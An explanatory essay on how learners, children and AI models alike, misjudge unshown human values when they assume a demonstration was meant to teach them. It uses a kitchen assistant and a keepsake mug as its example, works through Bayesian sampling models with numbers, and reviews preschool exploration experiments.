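# What learners miss about human values when they assume they are being taught

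## Being shown something and merely seeing it

Learning from demonstration means working out what a person wants, or how to do something, by watching that person act. Children and some machines learn this way. What a learner can conclude depends partly on why it thinks the person acted. The person may have just been doing a task, or may have chosen those actions to teach the learner. A learner that believes it is being taught can infer a lot from a single example, because it can ask why the person chose that example and left out others. This inference can mislead the learner, because people leave things out for many reasons.

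Suppose the owner of a kitchen wipes the counters and the table while an assistant, human or robot, watches. A cracked mug that belonged to her grandmother sits on a high shelf, and she wants to keep it safe despite the crack. But she doesn't clean the shelf or mention the mug, so nothing she does shows that she wants to keep it. The next week the assistant cleans the kitchen alone and finds the mug, which most households would throw away.

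The assistant sees the same wiping either way, but what it learns about the mug depends on why it thinks she did it. If it thinks she was just cleaning, it learns that she likes clean counters, and it still thinks, as it did before, that a cracked mug is probably rubbish but possibly a keepsake. If it thinks she was teaching it to look after her kitchen, it assumes that a helpful teacher would have pointed out anything she couldn't replace. She didn't point out the mug, so it concludes that the mug is ordinary and throws away something she can't replace.

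Shafto, Goodman and Frank, in *Learning from others*, use coffee to illustrate the difference between being shown something and merely seeing it. Someone living in Paris wants to find the city's best coffee and sees three people each buy a cup: a tourist and two neighbours, Véronique and Madeleine. Madeleine notices the observer and nods at her coffee. The tourist probably picked his café at random, and Véronique knows the area but may have been in a hurry. Madeleine knows the area and wants the observer to know too, so the observer should try her café. The same reasoning applies to what a person leaves out. If a man announces that he loves squeaking and squeaks a toy, the toy may also do other things. But if he squeaks it to teach someone how it works, and then stops, the learner has reason to think that squeaking is all it does.

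### Literal and pedagogic learners

The owner's wiping is a *demonstration*, which is behaviour from which a learner infers what a person wants, whether or not the person meant to teach. The learner tries to infer her *reward function*, a numerical description of how good each outcome or action is for her. A clean counter scores high, a sticky one low, and the mug in the bin much lower. People don't have these numbers in their heads, but the function gives a learner something definite to estimate. An *unshown value* is something she cares about that her demonstration does not reveal, like the safety of the mug.

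The *teaching assumption* is the learner's belief that a knowledgeable, helpful person chose the evidence in order to inform the learner. A *pedagogic learner* interprets behaviour under that assumption. A *literal learner* interprets behaviour as someone pursuing her own goals, with no intent to inform. "Literal" here does not mean taking words at face value. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) applies the two labels to people as well as robots. A literal human pursues the objective directly, while a pedagogic human picks actions that will convey the objective to a literal robot.

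Either kind of learner can be reasonable, because people behave differently when they teach. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, give the example of cooking a chicken. A cook making dinner simply avoids contaminating the other food. A cook teaching a novice makes sure the novice sees her wash her hands after touching the raw meat. A literal learner would see the hand-washing but miss that she was emphasising it. Ho and colleagues point out that machines' usual methods for inferring goals from behaviour treat the person as merely doing the task.

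### Why a value goes unshown

The owner may have thought it obvious that anyone would ask before throwing out a mug from a high shelf. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the goals that designers give to machines with contracts between people, which routinely leave gaps. Suppose someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room and pays by the box. If there is a vase in the path, the worker walks round it even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because law and custom fill the gap with an implied term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would ignore the vase. The robot example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which says the designer should have asked for the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". But common sense depends on the setting. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that nobody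 cares about the vase if the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need.

A person's behavior may also fail to show what she values because no occasion to show it arose. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes simulated rooms in which a robot arrives after a woman called Alice has been moving about. In one room, a vase stands in Alice's way. The robot finds it intact and infers that she walked around it because she cares about it. In another room, the vase stands far from any route Alice would sensibly have taken, so its survival is no evidence of whether she cares about it. The robot's estimate of how much she minds broken vases stays near zero, and it breaks the vase, which is on its own route.

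That robot was a literal learner, so it didn't assume it was being taught. It still did the damage because it treated a lack of evidence as evidence that nobody cared. The mug therefore isn't automatically safe with a literal assistant either. But watching the owner gives a literal assistant no reason to become surer that the mug is worthless, so it stays in doubt and has a reason to ask.

It is also possible that the owner never thought of the mug. Shah and colleagues note that people easily forget preferences that their surroundings already satisfy, and a preference about a mug that has stood safely on its shelf for twenty years could easily be forgotten this way. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) reports a study of this sort of forgetting. MBA students listed everything that had mattered to them in choosing a business school, a choice they had made not long before,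 and then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a list of 28. The 62 students who completed the exercise correctly ticked 13.6 objectives on average, of which they had come up with only 6.0 on their own and recognised the other 7.6 from the list. Seventy-one per cent had left out at least one of the five objectives they went on to rank highest, and 10% had left out the most important one. People may tick things on a printed list that they don't much care about, so the 7.6 is perhaps too high, but it is harder to explain the omissions from the top five that way.

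What the assistant should do depends on which of these happened. If the owner thought the mug's status was obvious, she will explain it when asked. If no occasion arose, an assistant that keeps watching may one day see her lift the mug down with both hands to dust the shelf. But if she didn't think of it, an open question such as "is there anything else I should know?" may not remind her, and the assistant will do better to show her the mug and ask about it. The MBA students could likewise recognise what they had failed to recall.

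### When silence carries information

Omissions can still be evidence. *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2011) sets out when a learner may rely on them. It defines a teacher as any "knowledgeable, helpful communicative partner" who instructs someone who knows less, in or out of a classroom. The teacher has to know the answer, because someone still finding out how a toy works can't be expected to show all its functions, and the learner can't infer anything from what she leaves out. She also has to choose her examples for the learner's benefit and have time to finish, since a learner whose teacher breaks off halfway can't tell whether more was coming. Statistical models of learning express these conditions as an assumption about how the evidence was produced, and changing that assumption can change the conclusion drawn from the same evidence.

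Lessons in a kitchen don't always meet those conditions. The owner is helpful enough, but to be knowledgeable about her own values she would need to have them all in mind that morning, and the results of Bond and colleagues suggest that people don't. She would also need to know what the assistant doesn't know, or she will skip whatever she believes it already understands. If the phone rings while she is on the second counter, she never gives the rest of the lesson. Even a complete lesson in wiping counters doesn't teach the assistant what to keep, so her silence about the mug is informative only if she was trying to teach the care of the whole room.

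Outward signs of teaching don't prove that someone is teaching. Eye contact and a friendly "watch this" often accompany real teaching, which may be why learners find them useful. But Bonawitz and colleagues argue that even when these signs are present, a learner should stop treating the evidence as teaching if the person clearly wasn't choosing it to inform.

### Two ways to be wrong

A learner can miss a value that a person holds but didn't show, and so throw away a mug she wanted to keep. Gweon and Asaba (2018) explain that young learners in particular may find it hard to spot a teacher who leaves things out, because what she does show is still true. The counters do need wiping, so the learner has no false statement to catch. Its mistake lies entirely in its own assumption that she showed it everything that matters.

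A learner can also infer a value that the person does not hold. Suppose the owner used a blue cloth because it was the nearest one. A literal assistant will give that choice little weight. An assistant that believes she chose every detail to teach it something may conclude that counters should be wiped with the blue cloth, and look for it every week.

Children do something similar. Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011), in *Children's imitation of causal action sequences*, showed preschoolers strings of three actions on a toy that sometimes played music. Whenever the music played, the last two actions were the same and only the first varied, which made the first action look unnecessary. When the experimenter said she didn't know how the toy worked, 10 of 27 children copied a whole successful string and 7 performed just the last two actions. When she told another 27 children that she would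 show them how the toy worked, 14 copied a whole string and none performed just the last two actions. The remaining children in each group did something else. The groups are small, and steps in working a toy are not values, but the inference that an action must matter because someone demonstrated it is the same one that sends the assistant looking for the blue cloth.

An omission can produce this error too. Milli and Dragan describe a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement but doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass. It watches a person take the pavement. If grass is fine, someone who is merely going somewhere is as likely to take one as the other, so a literal robot only leans towards thinking that the grass is off limits. A pedagogic robot assumes the person is teaching, and a teacher would have walked on the grass to show that it was fine. The robot therefore draws a much firmer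 conclusion, and if the person was only walking home, it may have inferred a rule that doesn't exist. The assistant in the kitchen took an omission to mean that the owner didn't care, while this robot takes one to mean that the person does. The inferences differ because they depend on what a teacher would have done if the opposite were true. An owner who treasured the mug would have pointed to it, and a person who didn't mind the grass would have stepped on it.

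Conversely, when a person is teaching and the robot assumes she is just going about her business, it infers too little from what she does. An owner who slowly lifts the mug down and sets it back with exaggerated care means much more by it than a literal assistant will pick up.

### Where the evidence comes from

Bonawitz and colleagues found that preschoolers explored a toy less widely after a teacher showed them one of its functions than after an adult seemed to discover the same function by accident. But in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, another study of preschoolers, instruction narrowed children's play only when it was combined with a demonstration. Experiments like these can establish that real learners draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out, but not, by themselves, that learners do the same with values, since what a toy does is a fact about the toy.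 Studies of how far people extend a category from a few examples, and of how they learn what a rule permits, come closer to the mug example, because the learner has to decide about cases that nobody has shown them.

Researchers who experiment with machines have control that psychologists don't. They write the reward function, so they can count exactly how often a learner gets it wrong, and they can switch the teaching assumption on and off while keeping the demonstrations fixed. But the worlds in these experiments are very small. In the task that Milli and Dragan used, a learner only had to find out which of three colours of tile were safe.

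Language-model assistants have to deal with people's ordinary, messy wishes, and some already do so in kitchens. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the GPT Astra model guided a humanoid robot through tidying a kitchen it had never seen, which included deciding what to keep and what to throw away. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports on a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoids for a home-cleaning service. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models in February on 205 scenarios with requirements that the user had left unsaid, and the best model passed 48.3% of the scenarios. Stronger models have come out since. This score measures how often an assistant misses something but not why, because an assistant that took the user's silence as permission and one that never considered the matter would both fail.

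## Why a helpful teacher's silence counts as evidence

The owner of the kitchen wiped her surfaces and did nothing about the mug. How much that should tell the assistant depends on how likely she was to do the same if she treasured the mug, and Bayes' rule is the standard way to work it out. A learner begins with a set of hypotheses and a *prior* for each, which is how strongly it believes that hypothesis before it sees anything. Once it sees some data d, its new belief in a hypothesis h is

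P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) ÷ Σ P(d | h′) P(h′)

Here P(h) is the prior, and P(d | h), the *likelihood*, is the probability of seeing those data if h is true. The denominator sums the same product over every hypothesis the learner is considering, so that the learner's beliefs total 1. If two hypotheses make the data equally likely, the ratio of the learner's beliefs in them doesn't change.

The learner's assumption about the source of its evidence enters the rule through the likelihood.

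### Evidence that nobody chose to be useful

*Weak sampling* is the assumption that evidence arises independently of the fact to be learned. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) illustrates it with a speaker who has the concept "cat" in mind, picks one of the n objects in a room at random, and says whether it fits her concept. She picks the desk with probability 1/n whatever her concept is. When she says the desk doesn't fit, the learner can rule out "furniture" but has no more reason than before to prefer "cat" to "dog".

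A learner can think something unlikely and still assume weak sampling. Bonawitz and colleagues give the example of a toy, where a child may believe from the start that extra functions are rare, but watching someone try one part at random gives her no further reason to think the untried parts do nothing.

Under *strong sampling*, the speaker picks at random from the things that are cats. If hypothesis h is correct, the chance of picking any particular cat is 1/|h|, where |h| is the number of things that fit h. The likelihood of n independent examples that fit h is 1/|h|ⁿ, so narrow hypotheses gain on broad ones with every example that fits both. Tenenbaum calls this the *size principle* in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*. He studied it with a game in which a computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100 according to a hidden rule, and the learner sees a few that it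 accepts.

*On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra et al., 2025) gives the example of 2, 16 and 4. All three are powers of two, of which there are seven up to 100 (counting 1), and all three are even numbers, of which there are fifty. The likelihood of the examples is 1/7³, or 1 in 343, under "powers of two", and 1/50³, or 1 in 125,000, under "even numbers". A learner who thought the two rules equally likely beforehand should now favour powers of two by about 364 to 1, up from about 7 to 1 after seeing only the 2. Under weak sampling, the odds would still be 1 to 1, because all three numbers fit both rules.

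So a learner can draw conclusions from what is missing even when nobody is teaching. If the rule were "even numbers", three random draws would very probably have included a number like 6 or 38.

Real evidence often falls somewhere between these two assumptions. *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, by Navarro, Dry and Lee, gives the example of someone learning how strong beer is. He tries a Victoria Bitter, then another, then two more Australian beers, and all four contain 4.5 or 4.6% alcohol. If these were independent draws from the world's beers, they would be good evidence that beer is never much stronger than that. But the second Victoria Bitter only repeats the first, and bars that serve one Australian beer tend to serve others, so a Belgian beer at 8.5% shouldn't greatly surprise him. Their model gives each observation a probability θ of being a fresh draw from the category,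 and otherwise treats it as weakly sampled. Its likelihood is then (1 − θ)/|X| + θ/|h|, where |X| counts every possible item. If θ is one in ten, the odds of 364 to 1 in the number game fall to about 9 to 1.

### Teachers and learners who allow for each other

*Pedagogical sampling* is the assumption that someone chose the evidence to raise the learner's belief in the truth. To choose well, the teacher has to predict what the learner will conclude, and to interpret her choice, the learner has to predict what she would have chosen. Shafto and colleagues express this as a pair of equations. Write T for the teacher's probability of showing something and L for the learner's resulting belief:

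T(d | h) ∝ L(h | d)^α

L(h | d) ∝ T(d | h) P(h)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". The equation for T makes the teacher favour demonstrations that would leave the learner believing the truth, and the equation for L is Bayes' rule with the teacher's choice as the likelihood. The exponent α measures how selective she is. When α is zero, she picks at random from whatever is true, and as α grows, she keeps more closely to the most helpful demonstrations. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout, so she chooses each demonstration in proportion to how strongly it would make the learner believe the truth.

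Because each equation depends on the result of the other, one can start with a learner who doesn't think anyone is teaching, work out what a helpful teacher would show that learner, and then work out what a learner who expected such a teacher would conclude. Repeating these steps until the numbers stop changing gives a solution. People don't have to do this calculation in their heads, because Shafto and colleagues present the equations as a description of the conclusions good reasoning reaches, whatever mental process produces them.

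A learner who knows the teacher is helpful can manage with fewer examples. Suppose a teacher has a rectangle on a board in mind, and the learner must find it from points marked as inside or outside. To be certain without a teacher's help, the learner needs six particular points, two inside to show how far the rectangle reaches and four outside to show where it stops. Two points from a helpful teacher are enough for a strong guess, because the learner knows the teacher would mark opposite corners. When Shafto and colleagues had 18 students play the teacher, the students placed their inside points much more densely in the corners than elsewhere. Students who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the points near the corners, while students who had picked the points themselves did not.

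Such a learner excludes the rest of the board although nobody marked it as outside. The assistant does the same with the mug.

### The kitchen in numbers

The assistant starts with two hypotheses: the owner cares only about clean surfaces, or she cares about both the surfaces and the mug. It assigns each a probability of 1/2. It then sees her clean the surfaces and nothing else.

Under weak sampling, the mug had no influence on what she did that morning, so the two likelihoods are equal and the assistant's belief that she values the mug stays at 1/2.

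A literal assistant gets the same answer, but only because wiping the counters served her purposes equally well under both hypotheses. In other cases, a person's purposes can be informative even when they aren't teaching. In *Learning from others*, Shafto and colleagues describe Bob, who presses two buttons on a box at once and turns on a light. A learner who ignores his purpose gives probability 1/3 to each explanation: the first button works alone, the second works alone, or the light needs both. If the learner knows that Bob understands the box and wanted the light on, the probability of "both" rises to 1/2, because Bob would have had no other option if the light needed both buttons. If Bob is teaching, it rises to about 2/3 after one round of reasoning and eventually to 1 with further rounds.

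Now suppose the assistant believes that the owner is teaching. If she cares about surfaces only, she has just that to show, so she shows it with probability 1. If she cares about both, she can show the surfaces, the mug, or both. She considers what a literal assistant would make of each. Surfaces alone would leave its belief in the truth at 1/2, and either demonstration with the mug in it would raise that belief to 1. She chooses in proportion to 1/2, 1 and 1, so she shows surfaces alone with probability 1/2 ÷ 5/2, or 1/5. When the assistant sees only surfaces, its belief that she values the mug becomes

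(1/5 × 1/2) ÷ (1/5 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 1/6

In the next round, she takes into account that showing surfaces alone would leave the assistant's belief at 1/6. Her weights become 1/6, 1 and 1, so she shows surfaces alone only 1/13 of the time, and the assistant's belief falls to 1/14. Each further round slightly more than halves that belief, so it approaches zero.

| What the assistant assumes | Chance that an owner who values the mug shows surfaces alone | Belief that she values the mug |
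|---|---|---|
| Weak sampling | The same as for an owner who doesn't | 1/2 |
| Strong sampling | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Teaching, one round | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| Teaching, two rounds | 1/13 | 1/14 |
| Teaching, three rounds | 1/29 | 1/30 |
| Teaching, in the limit | 0 | 0 |

The strong-sampling row treats her as picking at random from the three demonstrations that are true of her. Starting the recursion from that row would give 1/10 and then 1/22, and the limit would be the same. In *Learning from others*, Shafto and colleagues calculate that belief in a second function for the squeaking toy is 1/2 if the man is only enjoying the squeak. If he is teaching, it is about 0.31 after one round and zero in the limit.

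The exact figures depend on how many other things the teacher could have shown. *Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) works through a case like the kitchen with only one alternative demonstration, and the belief falls more slowly, from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/6 and 1/8. With ten ways of drawing attention to the mug, one round would lower it to 1/22. Someone therefore has to decide whether pointing at the mug and dusting it count as one demonstration or two, because the equations don't specify this.

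Yang and colleagues also prove that, with equal priors and as many demonstrations as hypotheses, the recursion ends in certainty if and only if there is exactly one way to pair each hypothesis with a different demonstration that could occur if it were true. Their version of the kitchen meets this condition because an owner who didn't care about the mug would never show it. Suppose instead that she might show it anyway, a tenth as readily as an owner who did care. If she then doesn't show it, the assistant's belief that she cares about it levels off at about 0.24 instead of reaching zero. So the assistant can become certain here only if it is sure that nobody would show a mug they didn't value.

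### Why the assistant stops asking

The next week, the assistant must either throw the mug away or ask her about it. Suppose asking always gets a true answer but carries a penalty of 2 for the interruption, and throwing away a mug she treasures carries a penalty of 10. The expected penalty for throwing the mug away is then 10 times the probability the assistant assigns to her valuing it. This is 5 for the literal assistant, so it asks. It is 1.67 for the pedagogic assistant after one round, which is less than the penalty for asking, so it throws the mug away.

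With these numbers, the assistant asks only while its belief is above 1/5. It would ask at lower beliefs if the mug were more valuable, but the loss needed to justify asking grows quickly with each round of reasoning. That loss would have to exceed 12 at a belief of 1/6 and 28 at a belief of 1/14. At a belief of zero, the assistant would not ask however large the loss.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the owner was doing. If she was teaching as the one-round calculation supposes, the assistant is right not to ask and saves 0.33 on average. If she was only cleaning, the true chance that she values the mug is still 1/2, so not asking loses 5 on average and saves 2, a net loss nine times as large as the possible gain. An assistant that has watched her wipe the counters should therefore still ask unless it is more than 90% sure that she was teaching. The threshold falls to 60% for an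 assistant that carries the recursion to its limit, because it would be more confident about what a teacher's silence meant.

Bonawitz and colleagues derive the same trade-off for children. Children who assume a lesson is complete learn from it efficiently, but they are less likely to discover if it left something out.

An assistant can also stop asking without believing that anyone is teaching it. Under strong sampling, one morning of watching the owner wipe the surfaces leaves its belief that she values the mug at 1/4 and its expected loss at 2.5, so it asks. Suppose she had wiped only the surfaces on two mornings before the mug came up. An owner who values both has three possible demonstrations and an owner who values only surfaces has one, so by the size principle the odds are 9 to 1 that she doesn't value the mug. The assistant's belief falls to 1/10 and its expected loss to 1, so it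 doesn't ask. Under weak sampling, it would still ask after a year of such mornings. Weak sampling seems closer to the truth here, because counters get dirty every week whatever she thinks about the mug, and the second morning of wiping is much like the second Victoria Bitter.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The 1/5 is the chance that an owner would leave out the mug even though she treasures it, has it in mind and wants the assistant to know about it. An owner who hasn't thought of the mug always shows surfaces alone, just like an owner who doesn't care about it, so her silence should leave the assistant's estimate at 1/2. The business students forgot objectives too, which suggests that this isn't rare. If the owner sometimes forgets the mug, the right estimate lies between 1/2 and the estimate for an owner who always has it in mind, depending on how often she forgets.

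The calculation also assumes she can show the mug as easily as the counters. Suppose she needs a stepladder to reach it, and is therefore only a quarter as inclined to choose either demonstration that includes it. Her weights are now 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and she shows surfaces alone half the time. After one round the assistant's belief falls only to 1/3, and further rounds never take it below 1/4. The expected loss therefore stays at 2.5 or more, and the assistant keeps asking however long it reasons. Yang and colleagues' equations include a term that could represent this, the teacher's prior inclination towards each set of data, but they make it uniform for their proofs.

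Another assumption is that the teacher and the learner have the same prior and that each knows this. Suppose the owner thinks anybody would be 90% sure that a mug on a high shelf is a keepsake. If the assistant really did start at 90%, the recursion would lower its estimate only to 70% when she says nothing. She can leave a keepsake mug unmentioned about a quarter of the time, since the assistant will probably guess right anyway. But if the assistant started at 50% and thinks she knows this, it will treat the same silence as near proof that the mug is ordinary.

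When both start at 90%, the equations have another solution, in which an owner who treasures the mug always shows it and silence means she doesn't treasure it. Either convention works if both people follow it. Shafto and colleagues note that such systems can have several solutions, and that the starting distribution can determine which one the reasoning reaches. An owner and an assistant who start from different distributions could each satisfy the equations and still misunderstand each other.

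The learner doesn't have to fix any of these assumptions in advance. Shafto and colleagues point out in *Learning from others* that a learner with a model of how both knowledgeable and ignorant people behave can work out which kind it is watching. In one model of infants' reasoning, the infant infers the sampling process too.

### Values the learner never considered

So far the assistant has had a hypothesis about the mug. Suppose instead that its only hypotheses are that the owner cares about the counters, or about the counters and the table. It then has no belief about the mug to raise or lower. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by a likelihood, so a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero, and one missing from the set is never included in the calculation. Weak, strong and pedagogical sampling differ only in the likelihood, so switching between them can't add a hypothesis about the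 mug. Reasoning about the teacher can't add one either. Yang and colleagues observe that if a hypothesis starts with no chance of producing a particular demonstration, that chance stays at zero through every round.

This assistant may not notice that anything is wrong. The probabilities it assigns to its hypotheses always sum to 1, so it can become certain that she cares only about the counters and the table. If it sees her lift the mug down with both hands, and it allows for occasional unexplained movements, it will conclude that she was clearing the shelf. It would be forced to notice a problem only if every hypothesis gave an observation zero probability, because Bayes' rule would then require dividing by zero. When the assistant comes to throw the mug away, it sees no possible loss and has no reason to ask, whether or not it believes she was teaching. Shafto and colleagues leave for future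 work problems in which a learner may meet new concepts.

The pedagogic assistant at 1/14 is better off than this. It doesn't ask, but if the owner later shows it the mug, its belief rises to 1, because an owner who cared only about surfaces wouldn't have done that. If an assistant instead carries the recursion to its limit and keeps the resulting zero as its prior for the following week, nothing the owner does from then on can raise its belief, even though it once had a hypothesis about the mug.

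## Experiments on how teaching changes children's exploration

The calculation predicts that a learner who believes the lesson is finished will stop looking for anything the teacher left out. Psychologists test this by giving a child a lesson on a toy, leaving the child to play with it, and counting how many other things the child tries.

### A toy with four functions

For the first of their two experiments, Bonawitz and colleagues built a toy out of plastic pipes. Pulling a yellow tube out of a purple one made a squeak. Pressing a button hidden in one end of a blue tube lit up the other end. A yellow pad played notes, and two black tubes held mirrors that showed a child her own face. The rest of the toy did nothing. The researchers tested 85 preschoolers, mostly four- and five-year-olds, one at a time in a quiet corner of a science museum.

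The experimenter taught 25 of the children by saying she was going to show them how her toy worked, pulling the yellow tube to make it squeak, announcing "This is how my toy works!" and pulling it again. She gave another 20 children the same lesson but broke off right after it, saying she had forgotten to write something down. She told 20 more that she had just found the toy, then made it squeak as if by accident. With the last 20, she looked at the toy but didn't make it squeak. She then encouraged every child to figure out how the toy worked and left them to play until they had finished.

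| How the child met the toy | Play time | Kinds of action tried | Share of play time on the squeaker | Other functions found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson | 119 s | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted lesson | 180 s | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Accidental squeak | 133 s | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No squeak | 206 s | 6.15 | n/a | 1.15 |

The third column of the table counts different kinds of action, so seven pulls on the tube count as one. On average, the taught children found about 40% fewer of the other functions than the rest did. They also gave up sooner, which left them less time to find things. But they already showed less variety in the first minute, when they tried 3.16 kinds of action and the other groups tried between 3.75 and 4.90.

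Teaching narrowed the children's play but didn't stop it, and the untaught children also missed more than half of the functions. The statistical tests compared the taught group with the other three groups combined, so they don't show that it differed from each one. The children who saw the accidental squeak, for example, played only about 14 seconds longer than the taught children.

The children may have had good reason to explore less. Bonawitz and colleagues gave the toy three more functions than the experimenter demonstrated, which they acknowledge was deceptive. A teacher who knew the toy and had time would have shown all four. With such a teacher, children who assumed they had seen everything would have been right, and would have missed little by stopping there. The researchers conclude that whether instruction is worth the reduced exploration depends on how much the teacher knows, how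 helpful she is and how likely the child is to find things out alone. They add that even an expert can't know what a child might discover that nobody has discovered yet.

### Overhearing a lesson

A good teacher fits the lesson to the pupil, so what a listener can infer from an overheard lesson depends on who is being taught. Suppose the owner of the kitchen shows her sister around and mentions only the new dishwasher. The sister grew up with the mug and already knows about it, so an assistant listening from the hallway should infer nothing about the mug from the owner's silence. If the owner is instead showing around a second assistant who is just as new to the house, the assistant in the hallway can treat the lesson as if it were the pupil.

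Bonawitz and colleagues tested this idea with 64 more preschoolers and the same toy. The experimenter taught one group directly. For two other groups, she walked to a table about two metres away and gave the lesson there, either to an unfamiliar child of about the same age or to the participant's own parent. For the last group, she went to the table alone, said aloud to herself that she liked to make her toy squeak, and squeaked it twice.

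| What the child saw | Play time | Kinds of action tried | Share of play time on the squeaker | Other functions found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lesson for herself | 70 s | 3.13 | 52% | 0.50 |
| A lesson for another child | 105 s | 3.94 | 60% | 0.75 |
| A lesson for her parent | 84 s | 5.31 | 37% | 1.31 |
| The experimenter amusing herself | 125 s | 5.13 | 36% | 1.00 |

Children who overheard another child being taught played almost as narrowly as children who were taught directly, but those who overheard their parent being taught explored about as widely as children who had watched the experimenter amuse herself. Total play time did not differ reliably between the groups, so the children who found fewer functions had not just given up earlier.

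Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that preschoolers expect another child, but not an adult, to know roughly what they know. A teacher might not show an adult the lights and the music because the adult already knows about them or wouldn't care. The researchers can't tell which reason the children had in mind, or whether the children thought adults knew more or less about toys. Any of these would be a reason not to treat a lesson given to a parent as complete.

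The experimenter amusing herself is the closest match in these studies to an owner who is only wiping her counters. She acts knowingly and on purpose, but not for the child. The children who watched her tried two more kinds of action, on average, than the children she taught.

### Other explanations for the narrower play

Children whose lesson was interrupted tried more kinds of action than children in the taught group, although both groups heard the same words and saw the same demonstration. This is good evidence against the idea that teaching only fixes a child's attention. Under that explanation, an adult who says "watch this" and repeats the demonstration makes the squeak stand out, and a child absorbed in squeaking does less with everything else without having concluded anything about the other tubes. The evidence isn't conclusive, because in the first minute the interrupted group was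 only slightly ahead, at 3.75 kinds of action against 3.16, and an adult who suddenly rushes off may break a child's concentration.

Attention could also explain the overhearing results if children watched an unfamiliar child more closely than their own parent. Bonawitz and colleagues say they can't rule this out but think it unlikely, because the children who overheard the parent's lesson were just as likely to learn the squeak.

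The wording alone doesn't seem to explain the narrower exploration. "This is how my toy works" is close to an outright claim that the toy does one thing, and a child who believed it wouldn't have to reason about what the teacher had left out. But the interrupted group and the children who overheard their parent's lesson heard the same sentence and explored more widely.

In a bachelor's thesis, *Flexible Minds in Context*, Sebree (2026) varied what a demonstrator said about a toy. She showed 220 young museum visitors a video in which a person with a light said either "This is how my toy works" or "I wonder how this toy works". The children then clicked through still pictures in which the person turned the light on, either by pressing it or by waving a finger in the air above it. When the children got the light to play with, those who had heard "I wonder" tried more kinds of action beyond pressing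 or waving, an average of 0.67 compared with 0.38 for the others. Nearly all of that difference came from the children who had seen the odd wave. The sentence made no reliable difference among those who had seen an ordinary press. It also did not change how much of their time the children spent on the action they had seen, whether that was the press or the wave.

Sebree had expected a weaker effect than in 2011 because there isn't much to do with a light except press it or wave at it. The result also can't show which difference between her two sentences mattered, because "I wonder" both avoids claiming that the toy does only one thing and shows the child that the speaker doesn't know.

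Compliance is harder to rule out as an explanation. A child may think the adult wants her to play with the squeaker, or that pulling the tube is the proper way to play, and leave the rest of the toy alone out of politeness. The experimenter invited every child to figure out how the toy worked and to stop whenever they liked. But the overhearing results fit this explanation as well as the researchers' own, since a child could easily assume that instructions to another child also apply to her, and that instructions to a parent do not.

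Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *Learning From Others and Spontaneous Exploration*, describe three conclusions a child might draw when she is taught to use a toy: that the toy has only one function, that the way she was taught is the best way to play with it, or that it is the only way allowed. Any of these would make her try fewer things, so we can't tell from what she tries which one she believes.

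There is better evidence for older children. Shneidman and colleagues cite 2014 experiments by Gweon, Pelton, Konopka and Schulz on what MIT News' *The whole truth* describes as teachers' "sins of omission". Six- and seven-year-olds watched a puppet teach a newcomer one function of a toy, which had no other functions for some of the children and three more for others. The children rated the puppet lower when it had left functions out, although its demonstration was the same in both cases. They seem to have taken the lesson as an account of what the toy does, and judged it incomplete. If they had taken it as advice on how to play, the extra functions would have given them no reason to lower the rating.

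### Repeating the experiment

The groups were small, with 16 to 25 children each, and families who visit science museums on weekdays are not typical, so it is important to check whether the result holds elsewhere.

Shneidman and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 77 American two-year-olds and a felt pyramid that beeped, buzzed and hid a mirror and an embroidered duck. Two of the researchers, Gweon and Schulz, had also worked on the 2011 study. Toddlers who had a lesson on the beeper spent 66% of their play time on it, compared with 48% after an interrupted lesson and 47% after an accidental beep. The taught toddlers also tried fewer kinds of action than the other groups, including a group that saw no demonstration. Toddlers explored no more after an accident or an interruption than with no demonstration, so the lesson made the difference. This helps answer another objection, that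 accidents and interruptions might be exciting enough to make children explore more than usual.

The same experiment gives an idea of what teaching is worth. Of the 18 toddlers who saw no demonstration, only two found the beep.

Many American parents teach their children constantly, so even two-year-olds, who haven't been to school, might narrow their play after a lesson out of habit. Shneidman and colleagues therefore tested 30 toddlers in an American city and 36 in five Yucatec Mayan villages in Mexico, where adults seldom give small children lessons and expect them to learn mainly by watching. About half of each group had a lesson on the beeper. The others saw the experimenter press it during a phone call, without looking at the child.

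Mayan toddlers tried 4.2 kinds of action on average after the lesson and 5.4 after the phone call. American toddlers tried 2.9 and 5.5. The lesson seems to have had about half as much effect on the Mayan children as on the American children, but with only 15 to 19 children in each condition, the difference between the cultures was not statistically significant. The experiment supports the claim that children narrow their play even without much experience of being taught, but it is too small to show that experience makes no difference.

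Experience does seem to matter. Among the 17 Mayan toddlers who had the lesson, the older half spent 85% of their play time on the beeper and the younger half 49%, and the researchers note that Mayan adults talk to children directly more often as the children grow. The American toddlers showed no such change with age. *Child-directed teaching and social learning at 18 months of age* (Shneidman, Gaskins and Woodward, 2016) compared imitation in younger infants from the same two cultures. American infants whom an adult taught directly on their first visit imitated more than those who only watched, but direct teaching made no difference for Mayan infants. Children may have to learn, at least in part, what a lesson implies, although this second study measured imitation rather than whether children ignored the alternatives.

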